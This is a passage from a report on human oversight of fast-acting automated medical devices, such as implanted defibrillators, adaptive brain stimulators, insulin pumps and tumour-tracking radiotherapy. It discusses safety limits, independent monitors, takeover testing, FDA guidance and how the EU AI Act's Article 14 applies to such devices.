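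A simple change to the settings prevented most of the unwanted treatment without anyone having to watch the device. A 60-second wait would even be long enough to consult a conscious patient, but the patient would lack the information to decide, because a racing heart can feel much the same whether the rhythm is dangerous or harmless.

Newer defibrillators keep their leads out of the heart, which avoids some complications but makes the signal harder to read. In the 849-patient PRAETORIAN trial (2020), 9.7% of patients with a lead under the skin had an inappropriate shock within four years, compared with 7.3% of those with a conventional lead, a difference that was not statistically significant. UNTOUCHED (2021) tested the under-skin device set to shock only at high heart rates, and 3.1% of patients had an inappropriate shock in the first year. In the 2022 pivotal study of a device with its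 lead beneath the breastbone, about one in ten patients had one in less than a year. Better settings have reduced inappropriate shocks, but each new way of sensing the heart can reverse some of that improvement.

### Stimulators that respond to the brain

The NeuroPace RNS System, which the FDA approved in 2013, treats epilepsy that drugs do not control. Surgeons place the device in the skull, with electrodes in or on the brain where the seizures start. The device continuously analyses the brain's electrical activity. One of its measures is line length, roughly the total distance the trace moves up and down in a short window, which grows when the signal becomes faster or larger. If the measure crosses a threshold, the device sends one or two short bursts of current to interrupt the seizure.

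The threshold can be fixed or can adapt to the patient's longer-term activity. Marks and colleagues describe two limits on how often the device may stimulate. It can treat one event at most five times in a row, then must wait until the abnormal activity has ended and a new event begins. Clinicians also set a maximum number of treated episodes a day. These limits prevent a faulty detection from causing endless stimulation, but a long seizure may continue after the fifth attempt.

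Patients can suspend treatment by holding a magnet within an inch of the implant, unless the clinician has disabled this feature. Treatment resumes when they take the magnet away. This gives them more control than most defibrillator patients have. But patients usually cannot feel the stimulation, and someone having a seizure may be unable to hold a magnet, so the magnet is more useful for planned pauses than for correcting the device in the moment.

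In a post-approval study, seizures fell by 82% overall among the 255 patients in the main analysis. The study had no comparison group, so researchers can't tell how much of the drop came from the stimulation and how much from changes in medication or the natural course of the illness.

Adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease uses electrodes deep in the brain that both deliver stimulation and record electrical activity. Power in the beta band, about 13 to 30 cycles a second, tends to rise when movement is slow and stiff, so the device increases stimulation when beta power is high and reduces it when beta power is low. A single-threshold version switches between two levels of stimulation. A dual-threshold version avoids constant switching by leaving stimulation unchanged while beta power is between an upper and a lower bound.

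Clinicians find the safe range by testing the patient after surgery to see at what stimulation strength symptoms improve and at what strength side effects begin. They then limit the device to the range between the two. Within that range, the device makes adjustments that patients could hardly make by hand, especially at night or when a change in the brain lasts only seconds.

The FDA approved Medtronic's adaptive system in February 2025, based on the ADAPT-PD trial. Marks and colleagues report that the dual-threshold version gave patients 1.3 more hours a day of good movement without troublesome involuntary movements than continuous stimulation did. When patients used whichever adaptive version they preferred, the gain was 1.4 hours. Side effects were similar, and most participants chose to keep the adaptive mode. Several of Marks's co-authors work for device makers, including Medtronic.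 A double-blind trial of a rival system from Newronika would be a stronger test, but it had not yet produced results.

The brain signal that an adaptive stimulator senses is only about a millionth of a volt, and the heartbeat can interfere with it in the same frequency band. If sensing fails, the device may return to continuous stimulation, which was already the standard treatment. The patient loses some of the benefit but stays treated, so this is a far better fallback than an insulin pump has. Some faults in the epilepsy implant are worse because the device stops detecting and treating seizures until a clinician reprograms it. A patient who cannot feel the stimulation may not notice that it has stopped.

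### What remote review can add

Clinicians can find such faults in data that patients send from home. The epilepsy implant keeps hourly counts of events for 28 days, but it has room for only 32 minutes of brain recordings. Even with daily uploads, the recordings cover only about 2% of the day. The device gives priority to the recordings most likely to matter, and patients or relatives can transfer data soon after a seizure. The clinician can therefore see how often the device responded, but can check only a sample of the brain activity that it responded to.

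A clinician can also use the recordings to test a change before making it, by replaying old activity with a different threshold to see which events the device would have caught or missed. When treatment lasts for years, this can help the clinician correct a poor setting that no one could have spotted as each burst occurred.

Trials of remote review for defibrillators have had conflicting results on whether it helps patients. In IN-TIME (2014), a trial of 664 patients with heart failure, 3.4% of those whose devices sent data daily died within a year, compared with 8.7% of those receiving standard care. REM-HF (2017), with 1,650 patients and weekly reviews, found no benefit. Daily data may have allowed staff to act sooner, but the trials also differed in other ways. Both approaches depend on someone reading the data and phoning the patient, and neither could have stopped a wrong shock.

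### Are patients the best-placed supervisors?

There is a strong case that patients are the overseers of their own insulin pumps. They are always present, know what they have eaten, and can feel some errors before a sensor registers them. People with diabetes and their families also built the first automated insulin systems in everyday use, years before companies sold any. Marks and colleagues say that these open-source systems still produce better results than commercial ones.

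People who build or configure their own pump are unusually motivated. Lal and colleagues write that the OpenAPS algorithm has more adjustable settings than any other, and that ideally someone with expertise in diabetes, the algorithm and how people use machines should tune them. Most patients and clinics lack that expertise. Enthusiasts' results are therefore weak evidence of how well a tired parent or a frightened teenager would manage.

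Automation can also reduce the work patients do to manage their diabetes. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in which 26 adults on dialysis used a system that did not require them to announce meals. Their glucose was in range 53% of the time, compared with 38% on their usual treatment, and most said they spent less time managing their diabetes. The one episode of severe low blood sugar during the automated period happened while the algorithm was not running.

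A user may do less each day but still has to carry spare supplies, wake for alarms and be ready to take over, a burden that is harder to measure in minutes. In a separate correction for Mobi pumps that can falsely report a motor failure, the FDA tells users to have a backup method of delivering insulin ready. This is good advice, but it makes patients responsible for protecting themselves from a manufacturer's error. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor oversight can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". This applies to a patient who is asleep while the pump is suspended.

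Patients are probably the best supervisors for errors that they can feel, that develop slowly and that leave them able to think, such as a wrong meal dose at lunchtime. For severe low blood sugar at night, an alarm that also reaches someone else may help more than training the patient further. A parent with the readings on their own phone can bring sugar to a child who hasn't woken, but an adult who lives alone may have nobody to receive the alarm.

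## Which designs let people set limits on actions they cannot follow?

People cannot approve each small dose of insulin or each movement of the metal leaves that shape a radiation beam, but they can set limits in advance. The most useful designs stop the device at the limit and give someone minutes to decide what to do next. Some radiotherapy clinics already pause treatment when the prostate moves too far. Pausing when a nearby organ is about to receive too much radiation has so far worked only in simulations.

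### Amount, rate and range

A limiter is a simple program or circuit between the controller and the part that acts on the patient. It checks each proposed output *u* against up to three conditions:

- *u* stays between a lowest and a highest value;
- *u* changes by no more than *r* per minute;
- the total delivered so far stays below a ceiling.

The range prevents a single extreme action, and the ceiling prevents moderate actions from adding up to an overdose. For a drug, the FDA suggests that the total should include what the body has not yet responded to, such as the insulin on board in a pump user. The rate limit turns a sudden fault into a slow one:

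time available = (harmful level − present level) / *r*

Suppose a pump is giving 2 ml an hour of a drug that becomes dangerous at 10 ml an hour. A faulty controller with no rate limit could jump to 10 at once. If the rate can rise by only 0.5 ml an hour each minute, reaching 10 takes 16 minutes, long enough for someone to answer an alarm. But the limit slows the pump just as much when the patient urgently needs more of the drug.

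A rate limit on a tracking beam can't give people time to react, because the leaves that shape the beam have to keep up with the tumour. A lung tumour that moves back and forth over a 20 mm range every four seconds reaches almost 16 mm per second. A leaf moving at that speed by mistake would travel 20 mm, the Swedish team's limit for the prostate, in 1.3 seconds. For a fast beam, people have to rely on limits on position and total dose instead.

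### Starting, pausing and resuming

Limits also apply to when automatic control may run. The FDA recommends entrance criteria so that automatic control starts only when the device has enough information about the patient. It also recommends a proper handover to the user when automatic control ends.

A device should have to meet a stricter condition to resume treatment than to continue it. If a radiation beam pauses when the target is more than 3 mm out of place and resumes as soon as it is back within that distance, the beam will switch on and off repeatedly when the target hovers near 3 mm. Requiring the target to return to within 2 mm prevents this. If the device cannot identify why it paused, a person should have to find out before it restarts. The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine let operators resume treatment without finding out.

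Staff can also schedule a pause during treatment to check the patient's position. They do this in STRICT-Lung, a trial for patients with tumours near the centre of the chest (European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology [ESTRO], 2026). The plans combine very high tumour doses with strict limits for nearby organs, so small shifts matter. Staff take a new scan after the first of six beams and correct the patient's position. In 47 patients, the median shift by the end of a session was 2.7 mm from the starting position, but 1.3 mm from the corrected one. Most of the movement happened early, apparently as the patients' tissues relaxed, so a check at that point is more useful than one halfway through. This early check needs no live dose estimate, but it cannot detect a shift during the last five beams.

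### A bladder limit from start to finish

A simulation that ESTRO (2026) published comes closest to a complete design for a dose limit. The researchers used the recorded prostate motion of 19 patients who had received 40 Gy in five sessions. The plans aimed to keep the volume of bladder that received 36 Gy or more (7.2 Gy per session) below 10 cm³. With an invented patient, the process would go like this:

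1. The oncologist approves a plan in which 6 cm³ of the bladder receives the high dose. Under the simulation's rule, treatment pauses if the forecast rises above 10 cm³ or more than 3 cm³ above the plan, as long as repositioning the patient would lower it by 0.5 cm³. This patient's limit is therefore 9 cm³.
2. During treatment, the machine takes a pair of x-ray images every 20 degrees of its rotation to locate the prostate.
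3. Software calculates the dose delivered since the last pair and adds it to the running total at each point in the body.
4. It then forecasts the final dose twice, once for a patient who stays in the present position and once for a patient whom staff move back:

forecast = dose delivered so far + dose from the rest of the plan at the assumed position

5. If the first forecast breaks the limit and the second is sufficiently better, the machine pauses.

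| Share of session delivered | Forecast if the patient stays | Forecast after repositioning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 cm³ | 6.0 cm³ | Treatment starts |
| 20% | 7.8 cm³ | 6.1 cm³ | Treatment continues |
| 40% | 9.4 cm³ | 6.9 cm³ | Machine pauses, staff reposition the patient |
| 60% | 7.0 cm³ | 6.9 cm³ | Treatment continues |

The patient receives no dose while the beam is off, so the radiographer can take a minute to look at the images and both forecasts. If the patient has slid along the couch, the obvious answer is to move them back. If the bladder has filled, repositioning may not help much, and staff must choose between emptying it, making a new plan and accepting more bladder dose to keep the tumour covered. That is a medical decision, so the oncologist should be available or have made it beforehand. Staff also need a new image before they resume, because the prostate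 may have moved while they were deciding.

In the simulation, no session exceeded the bladder limit under this rule, which also included a separate trigger for the prostate dose. Treatment stopped less often than it did in the clinic's actual practice, where staff repositioned the patient after two consecutive images showed an error above 1.5 mm. Many shifts of that size hardly affect the final dose, so a limit on the dose avoids stopping treatment for them.

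The result is limited because the researchers assumed that the bladder moved with the prostate. A real bladder also fills and changes shape, and the simulation could not show how often these changes would cause the rule to miss an overdose.

### How good is a live dose estimate?

Software can calculate dose quickly enough by looking up precalculated results or by simplifying the physics. In *Assessment of MLC tracking performance during hypofractionated prostate radiotherapy*, Fast, Kamerling and colleagues (2016) used precalculated data to update the dose 25 times a second, each time in less than 10 milliseconds. Keall and colleagues point out that such data cannot account for changes in anatomy that the earlier images did not show. DoseTracker simplifies the physics by treating the body as water with a flat surface. It is accurate enough for the liver and pelvis, but the lung would probably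 need a better model.

Stijnman, Borman and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time dose reconstruction and dose coverage forecasting*, ran a more complete calculation on the MR-guided Unity accelerator. Each small piece of the treatment took 82 milliseconds to calculate, and a forecast of the final dose took about 6.5 seconds. They tested the method with a block of radiation detectors on a moving platform. When the block drifted by 1 cm, the measured doses differed from the plan by 0.98 Gy (one standard deviation), or 13% of the session's dose, but from the live estimate by only 0.19 Gy, or 2.5%. The platform sent its position to the software, so the test did not include any error in finding the target.

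A forecast every 6.5 seconds is too slow to keep up with breathing but more than fast enough for a slowly drifting prostate. Because the forecasts still have some error, the machine should pause slightly before the dose reaches the true limit. With an error of 0.19 Gy, a margin of two standard deviations would lower a limit of 7.2 Gy at one point in the bladder to about 6.8 Gy.

Organs that change shape are harder to track. Stijnman and colleagues also tested a version that follows such changes, using a water bag that they deformed with a wooden roll. Its calculated dose was closer to the measured dose than the planned dose was, but it needed a new three-dimensional image every 10 seconds and stopped calculating for about three seconds each time.

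Clinical use has barely begun. A 2025 review by Keall and colleagues found only one report of live dose calculation during patients' treatment, and in that case nobody changed the treatment in response. *First clinical online real-time motion-including target and bladder dose reconstruction* (Klucznik, Ravkilde and colleagues, 2025) reported live calculation for the prostate and bladder together.

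Researchers are also trying to make the machine correct the dose automatically. In *The first experimental implementation of real-time dose-guided adaptive radiation therapy*, Hewson, Borman and colleagues (2026) had software compare the delivered dose with the plan and move the leaves to reduce the difference. The response took 545 milliseconds, compared with 354 for ordinary tracking, and a prediction model compensated for both delays. With one target, 95% of measuring points matched the reference dose, compared with 98% for ordinary tracking. With several targets, 94% matched, compared with 91% for ordinary tracking. The method could eventually improve treatment, but it gives staff no more say because the software makes its corrections without pausing for their approval.

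### Monitors that share a fault with the controller

A live dose estimate is a poor check on the tracking system if both use the same position signal. If the beam follows a misidentified marker, the dose calculation also puts the prostate in the wrong place and shows no error. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both the controller and its safeguard.

Even a small share of common faults removes most of the benefit of a second system. Suppose the controller and the monitor each fail in one session in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail in one session in a million. If a fraction β of failures affects both, the chance is roughly

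β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]²

where *p* is each system's failure rate. With β at 10%, both fail about once in 10,000 sessions, 100 times as often. The three safeguards on the Lund FLASH machine have this weakness because they share a computer and a switch.

A monitor therefore needs its own sensor. *Investigation of a real-time EPID-based patient dose monitoring safety system* describes a monitor that uses the accelerator's imaging panel, which records the treatment beam after it passes through the patient. Software compares the accumulating image with a predicted one. In tests with simulated errors, it detected the wrong patient, plan or beam angle two seconds after treatment began, which is early enough to stop most of a wrong treatment but too late to help when the machine misjudges a breath.

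A detector can also sit beside the organ. *Real‐time in vivo dosimetry for SBRT prostate treatment using plastic scintillating dosimetry* describes a 2016 case in which doctors used a rectal balloon containing two small radiation detectors. These measured the dose at the rectal wall almost immediately, without relying on the tracking system's estimate of where the rectum was, but only at two points.

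A separate sensor does not help if the monitor checks its readings against predictions from a corrupted file. When Scott Jerome-Parks's plan lost its leaf positions, an imaging panel would have shown a mismatch if its predicted image came from the approved plan, but not if it came from the machine's faulty copy, which specified an open beam.

A radiotherapy monitor can usually just turn off the beam, but a monitor on a drug pump may do better to override the main controller and switch to a simpler one with a narrower range.

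### Limits that are wrong or too tight

The machine will enforce a limit even if the limit is wrong. *Lead-Time Simple Exponential Smoothing as a Configurable, Uncertainty-Aware Framework for Adaptive Radiotherapy* (2026) points out that most published links between dose and harm come from planned doses, not from what patients actually received. Suppose the plan was for patients to receive a high dose in 10 cm³ of tissue, but they received it in 12 cm³ and few were injured. Limiting the delivered volume to 10 cm³ would then be stricter than the evidence requires. If they received it in only 8 cm³, the same limit would be too loose.

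A limit for one organ also leaves others unprotected. Keall and colleagues cite work on prostate cancer that has spread to the pelvic lymph nodes. When the prostate moved by 1 cm and the beam followed it, the nodes could receive a dose 14% too low, because they had not moved. This shortfall would not have violated a rule that covered only the prostate and bladder.

Applying a limit to a whole course of treatment is also difficult because software has to match each point in today's bladder with the same point in yesterday's. *Interfractional dose accumulation for MR-guided liver SBRT* compared seven matching algorithms on 27 liver treatments, and the results varied by patient and session. The total dose shown for a course may therefore depend partly on which algorithm the hospital uses, even if the number looks exact.

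Tight limits can cause needless stops. Stijnman and colleagues replayed one patient's prostate motion and forecast how much of the target would receive at least 95% of the prescribed dose, assuming the prostate would not move any further. The forecast fell to 89.5%. A machine set to pause below 95%, the threshold at which their hospital reviews a session afterwards, would have stopped. But the prostate drifted back, and the final figure was 97.5% without any intervention.

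Waiting to see whether the target drifts back is more reasonable for a tumour than for a healthy organ. Later beams may make up for a tumour's missing dose, but they can't undo excess dose to an organ such as the bladder. For healthy organs, Stijnman and colleagues suggest starting from the planning limits with a threshold of 5 to 10%.

### Controllers that learn

Limits work on a neural network as they do on any other controller, because a limiter checks only the controller's output. But they stop only failures that push the output past them. A network that misidentifies a blood vessel as the edge of a tumour might aim the beam 4 mm to one side for the whole session. The beam would never approach a 20 mm limit on position, and its movements would look smooth.

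Training between sessions makes this harder to rule out. In *Closed-loop coupling of personalised and foundation models for real-time treatment guidance* (2026), researchers simulated MRI-guided tracking for three liver patients and used the first session to train the model for the second. This may suit the model better to the patient, but nobody could test that exact model before the course of treatment began. The hospital would need an automatic test before each session and a limit on how far the model can disagree with an independent measurement.

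The monitor can use machine learning too. Bedford and Hanson (2022), in *A recurrent neural network for rapid detection of delivery errors*, found that a neural network using data from the imaging panel detected errors 30% earlier than fixed thresholds and avoided false alarms. Staff can understand a fixed threshold more easily, so a cautious design would keep one as a backup while letting the network stop treatment sooner. However, if the monitor and the controller learned from the same images, they may miss the same errors.

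### Releasing control gradually

Hospitals can limit the damage from unknown faults by giving a system more power only as evidence accumulates. A live dose system could begin by calculating silently during treatment, and physicists would check its results afterwards. It could then show its forecasts and let staff decide whether to pause. Later it might pause treatment itself, and eventually make small corrections within approved limits. The published clinical use is still at the first stage.

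A run of sessions without failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a system has had no failures in *n* independent sessions, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After 300 such sessions, for example, the rate could still be about 1 in 100.

At the advisory stage, as with the new plans at Homburg, a high acceptance rate would not show whether staff were still checking the suggestions. Asking staff to record their own decision before they see the forecast, at least in a sample of sessions, would help to show this.

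### Reading the logs afterwards

People can review a device's records between sessions and correct its limits. The FDA suggests that devices log mode changes, automatic adjustments, clinician interventions and everything the user enters. A reviewer can then see, for example, that a pump reached its maximum rate four times in one night.

Duncan and colleagues note that when a target moves, the machine's log can reveal errors in leaf positions but not where the target was relative to the beam, and it cannot check the tracking system independently. *Delivered dose quantification in prostate radiotherapy using online 3D cine imaging* combined logs with MRI images taken during treatment to reconstruct the dose from each session. For patients receiving 20 sessions of 3.1 Gy, the usual margins were adequate, but in a few sessions a filling bladder or rectum caused large errors. An average over the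 whole course could hide those sessions, which a reviewer most needs to see.

Reviewing every session is worthwhile. *Using eclipse scripting to fully automate in‐vivo image analysis* cites a study of incidents reported by clinics. Imaging-panel checks before treatment would have detected only 6% of them, checks during the first session 74%, and checks during every session 91%. Workload and uncertainty about how to interpret the results have kept many hospitals from checking every session. In the panel study with live monitoring, 7% of checks raised a flag, and some of the flags came from faults in the detection system itself. At that rate, a clinic with 100 sessions a day and one check per session would have seven flags to investigate each day.

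### Is a limit a form of oversight?

There is a good argument that setting a limit in advance counts as oversight. An oncologist who accepts a limit of 9 cm³ for a patient has weighed damage to the bladder against control of the cancer, and the machine applies that decision more consistently than someone watching a screen could. Doctors already oversee people this way when they prescribe a range and let a nurse adjust a drug within it. When the forecast reaches the limit, the staff have the information, time, means and authority to decide what happens next.

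The argument against calling this oversight is that a fuse also enforces a limit somebody chose, but an electrician who chooses a fuse does not oversee the appliance. People can set limits only against dangers they have thought of, and within those limits the device acts without human judgment, even when it makes a steady 4 mm error. The seminar participants who defined oversight as typically a run-time activity would probably call the limit a design measure and count only the decision after the pause as oversight.

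A limit seems to count as human oversight if someone responsible for the patient knows what it is, can change it and decides what to do when the device reaches it. The bladder limit meets these conditions. A maximum leaf speed that the manufacturer fixed and clinicians don't know about is not oversight, although it is good engineering and may prevent many injuries. The bladder limit provides oversight only of the bladder dose, and only as far as the estimate is right, so a hospital could not use it to claim that people oversee the whole treatment.

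## What do regulators require?

Regulators require manufacturers to show that a fast device is safe, but neither the US guidance nor the EU's AI Act sets a maximum time within which a person must be able to step in. The FDA recommends testing whether users can take over when automatic control fails. EU law will require manufacturers to design AI-based devices so that people can oversee them, but this duty starts only in August 2028 and may never apply directly to medical devices. The most concrete requirements for the fastest hazards are in technical standards, which rely on automatic protection.

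### Taking over from a closed loop

The FDA issued its guidance on closed-loop devices in September 2023, almost eight years after a public workshop on their use in critical care. Its examples of such devices include anaesthesia machines, ventilators, insulin pumps and systems that warm or cool a patient.

According to the FDA, one benefit of automation is safe treatment when time constraints make manual control unsuitable. The agency also expects manufacturers to look for the new hazards automation brings, such as complacency and loss of situational awareness.

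Its most specific advice on human response concerns fallback modes that depend on a person. The manufacturer should design such a mode around "the user's reaction time" and then verify that users can do what it requires. In effect, the manufacturer has to show that

time to notice the alarm + time to understand it + time to take over < time until harm

The FDA asks manufacturers to identify who will use a device, where, with what training and under how much supervision. The same drug pump could therefore pass for use in an operating theatre but fail for use on a ward, where help may take longer to arrive. Suppose a sensor comes loose, the pump switches to a fixed rate, and the patient could come to harm after five minutes. An anaesthetist beside the pump might take over in 30 seconds, but a ward nurse who is helping another patient might need four minutes to reach the bedside and two more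 to reprogram the pump.

Handing control back to the device is risky because the controller may have no record of any extra doses the nurse gave by hand while the automation was off. The FDA recommends that the device prompt the user to enter these doses before it resumes, so that its limits on the total dose still work.

The takeover test has a gap, because the fallback mode starts only when the device detects a fault. If a controller hides a bleed by raising the blood pressure, it is working normally, so the fallback mode does not start. The FDA partly addresses this through its advice on displays and by recommending that clinical studies record how users respond to the device in realistic conditions. It acknowledges that manufacturers cannot always predict the mistakes people will make with automation before they see the device in use.

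### Which devices the guidance covers

A beam that tracks a tumour appears to fall outside the FDA's guidance, which defines a closed-loop device as one that adjusts or maintains a physiologic variable, meaning a changing quantity or condition in the patient. The beam responds to the tumour's position but does not change it. The same is true of a laser that follows a moving eye. The FDA considers some of the advice relevant to implants such as brain stimulators and pacemakers, but notes that years of continuous use may raise further questions.

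The clearest American guidance on reaction time applies mainly to devices that give people minutes to respond. Manufacturers of tracking beams must still control the risks of delay and human error under the general rules for medical devices, but this guidance does not explain how.

The guidance is also not binding. "Should" means that the FDA recommends something, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. The guidance still influences manufacturers, because their duty to verify and validate a design is binding, and the FDA expects those applying to sell a closed-loop device to justify which recommendations apply to it.

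### Faster rules and learned rules

An established treatment rule can affect patients differently when a machine applies it faster. The FDA gives the example of a decision table that clinicians tested by changing an infusion once an hour. A controller could apply the same table much more often, perhaps before the body has responded to the previous change. The manufacturer should examine how this affects the patient and not rely on the original study alone.

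The FDA is much less specific about machine learning. It leaves detailed recommendations out of the guidance and invites manufacturers to discuss their plans individually. An application should still describe the model, how the developers trained it, and how they separated training data from test data. It should also explain why the patients in the data represent those the device will treat.

The guidance contains no separate takeover test for learned controllers. This is reasonable for failures that trigger an alarm, because the nurse's task is much the same whichever kind of algorithm has failed. The omission matters more for faults the device does not detect, because a neural network's rare failures may not appear in the manufacturer's test cases.

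### How much does a user test prove?

A takeover test is better at finding a bad design than at showing that people will almost always respond in time. The FDA suggests in its general human factors guidance that at least 15 people from each user group be tested. If all 15 take over successfully, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). About 300 people would all have to take over successfully to show, with the same confidence, that fewer than one user in 100 would fail.

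People in a test are also probably quicker than they would be on an ordinary shift, because they expect something to happen.

A small test is still worthwhile because it can reveal important problems, such as six of 15 nurses being unable to find the button that restores manual control. But if all 15 succeed, that is not evidence that a slow or distracted nurse will protect the patient. If failure would be fatal, the device needs a fallback that stays safe even when nobody comes.

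### What the technical standards add

The FDA recommends that manufacturers follow IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for closed-loop medical controllers, or an equivalent method. Under the standard, engineers specify how the controller should respond, analyse the disturbances that may affect it, define its fallback mode and log its variables.

An invented example shows what specifying the response involves. An anaesthetist raises a patient's target blood pressure from 65 to 75 mmHg:

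| Measure | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | How long the pressure takes to reach the new target | 4 minutes |
| Overshoot | How far it goes past the target | 4 mmHg, or 40% of the change |
| Settling time | How long until it stays close to the target | 9 minutes |
| Steady-state deviation | The gap that remains | 1 mmHg |

These figures can help the person watching the device as well as the engineer. An anaesthetist who knows that the pressure normally overshoots by 4 mmHg can leave the device alone when that happens, and has reason to look more closely if it overshoots by 15 mmHg. Without knowing this, they may interrupt a working device or ignore a malfunction.

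IEC 60601-2-1, the standard for electron accelerators used in radiotherapy, requires two systems for monitoring the dose, so that one can still end the irradiation if the other fails. A timer provides a further backup. The operator must also be able to stop the machine from the control panel, but protection against an overdose does not depend on the operator noticing one.

This is the right approach for a fault that lasts less than a second, and it is what the patients at Tyler needed. But it protects against only one kind of error, because the dose monitors measure the radiation as it leaves the machine, not where it lands in the patient. If the tracking software follows the wrong marker, both monitors could record the planned number of monitor units while the beam misses the tumour by 5 mm.

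### European device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, applies whether or not a device uses AI. Its highest-risk class, class III, includes treatment devices whose built-in diagnostic function largely determines how they treat the patient, such as closed-loop systems. An independent testing organisation, called a notified body, must assess these devices before the manufacturer can sell them.

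The regulation also requires radiotherapy machines to allow reliable monitoring and control of the dose. It requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error, but has no general article on human oversight. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does have one, for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. If a medical device needs a notified body's assessment, an AI system is high-risk when it is the device itself or a safety component of it.

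### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A manufacturer can build them into the device or specify measures for the hospital to carry out. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the EU adopted in July 2026, amended the Act but left Article 14 unchanged.

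The manufacturer has to enable the people responsible for oversight to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

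The words "safe state" matter in medicine because a button that cuts the power would be a good way to comply for a radiotherapy beam but a poor one for a ventilator.

The requirement on automation bias is modest. A manufacturer could add a warning about bias to its training course without changing how operators behave, just as AI training did not stop the doctors in Pakistan from following wrong answers from ChatGPT.

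Devices that patients use at home fit the article less well. The article is written for systems that a manufacturer supplies to a "deployer", who assigns people to oversee them, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A patient with an AI-controlled insulin pump would therefore not be a deployer, despite doing most of the overseeing in practice. A clinic that prescribes the pump and reviews its records might be a deployer, but its staff would not be watching the pump overnight.

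### Could a tracking beam comply?

A tracking beam could probably comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, even though nobody could correct its individual movements. A radiographer can monitor the system's estimate of its own error, decide not to use tracking, switch to a backup plan and stop the beam. The beam halts in a safe state within a fraction of a second of the command.

The word "effectively" makes the answer less certain. The aim of oversight under Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health and safety. On a strict reading, the manufacturer has not enabled effective oversight of a 300-millisecond error, because nobody can press a stop button in time to prevent it. That reading would rule out any AI system that can injure someone faster than a person can react, however good its automatic protection.

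A more flexible reading, in which some actions need not wait for a person, seems more plausible. The Act has separate requirements for risk management and robustness, and it accepts backup and fail-safe systems as ways to achieve robustness. Oversight is meant especially for the risks that remain after those requirements are met. The article on oversight also says that oversight should fit the system's level of autonomy, which would make little sense if a person had to approve every action. Under this reading, a manufacturer could use automatic interlocks for errors that last milliseconds and rely on the radiographer for those that last minutes.

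Under this reading, a manufacturer could technically comply by supplying a stop button that does nothing about the main danger. The best protection is to require the manufacturer to list the hazards and state which ones a person can stop.

FLASH radiotherapy is a harder case because, if an AI system controlled the beam, the operator could stop it before it fired but not during the fraction of a second in which it delivered the dose. Whether this would comply may depend on when the system is "in use". People have a real chance to intervene if that includes preparing the patient and arming the machine, but not if it means only the time when the beam is on. No court has had to decide this, since the duty does not yet apply.

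### Is a conventional controller an AI system?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers an automatic device only if the device meets the Act's definition of an AI system, which is one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions. The Act's introduction excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines from February 2025 also exclude some established statistical methods, including certain uses of linear regression.

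Applied to the components in this field, the definition gives some clear answers and some doubtful ones:

| Component | AI system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PID controller with fixed constants | Almost certainly not | People chose the equation and the constants |
| Model predictive control | Often not, but unclear | It calculates its own plan, using a model and a goal that people specified |
| Linear regression that forecasts breathing | Probably not | It learns from data, but by a simple, established method |
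| Correlation model that the software refits during treatment | Unclear | People fixed its form, and the patient's breathing sets its values |
| Neural network that finds the tumour in an image | Yes | It learned from examples how to produce its output |

The Therac-25's software would not have counted as an AI system, so Article 14 of the EU AI Act would not have applied to it. A conventional controller can act as fast as a neural network and injure a patient as badly, so whether a device uses AI is a poor guide to whether people need help overseeing it.

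The European Union has a reason for drawing the line there. Its 2026 regulation describes the high-risk requirements as addressing dangers specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour, bias and a lack of transparency, and as adding to product law without duplicating it. That explains the extra rules on training data but is less convincing for oversight.

Where the boundary of the AI system is drawn also affects which part of a machine people must be able to oversee. If a neural network finds a marker and a conventional controller moves the collimator leaves, the AI system may include only the network. This could direct attention to where people can help, because a radiographer can sometimes catch a misidentified marker but not a misplaced leaf.

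### When the duties start

The European Union has postponed its rules for AI in regulated products by a year. The original date was 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, so older articles by law firms and trade publications are now out of date. The EU attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slow progress in setting up enforcement authorities.

| Date | What happens under the amended Act |
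|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI rules with product law |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which overlapping duties manufacturers may skip |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
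| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Commission could limit Article 14 for some medical devices. The amended Act allows this if product law gives equal or higher protection and overall protection does not fall. Since the Medical Device Regulation has no general article on oversight, the Commission would have to find equivalent protection in the Regulation's separate rules on user error, alarms and dose control. It might find this for a device with strict takeover tests, but a limit would be harder to justify for a device with only a stop button.

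Many existing devices will be exempt from the new duties. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A tracking system that first goes on sale in 2027 could still be sold to new hospitals in 2032 without having to comply with Article 14. The 2030 deadline for public authorities may end this exemption for some public hospitals, if they count as public authorities.

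Until then, manufacturers and organisations that use AI have a weaker training duty, which is to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. The European Union rewrote this duty in 2026 and added that these organisations do not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. A hospital could comply by holding a course, even if a radiographer left it unable to recognise a misidentified marker.

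### A narrower idea of a safety component

The 2026 amendments also clarify which parts of a product count as safety components. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The European Union explains that a component does not qualify just because it is inside a regulated product. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or non-safety aspects of automation does not qualify either.

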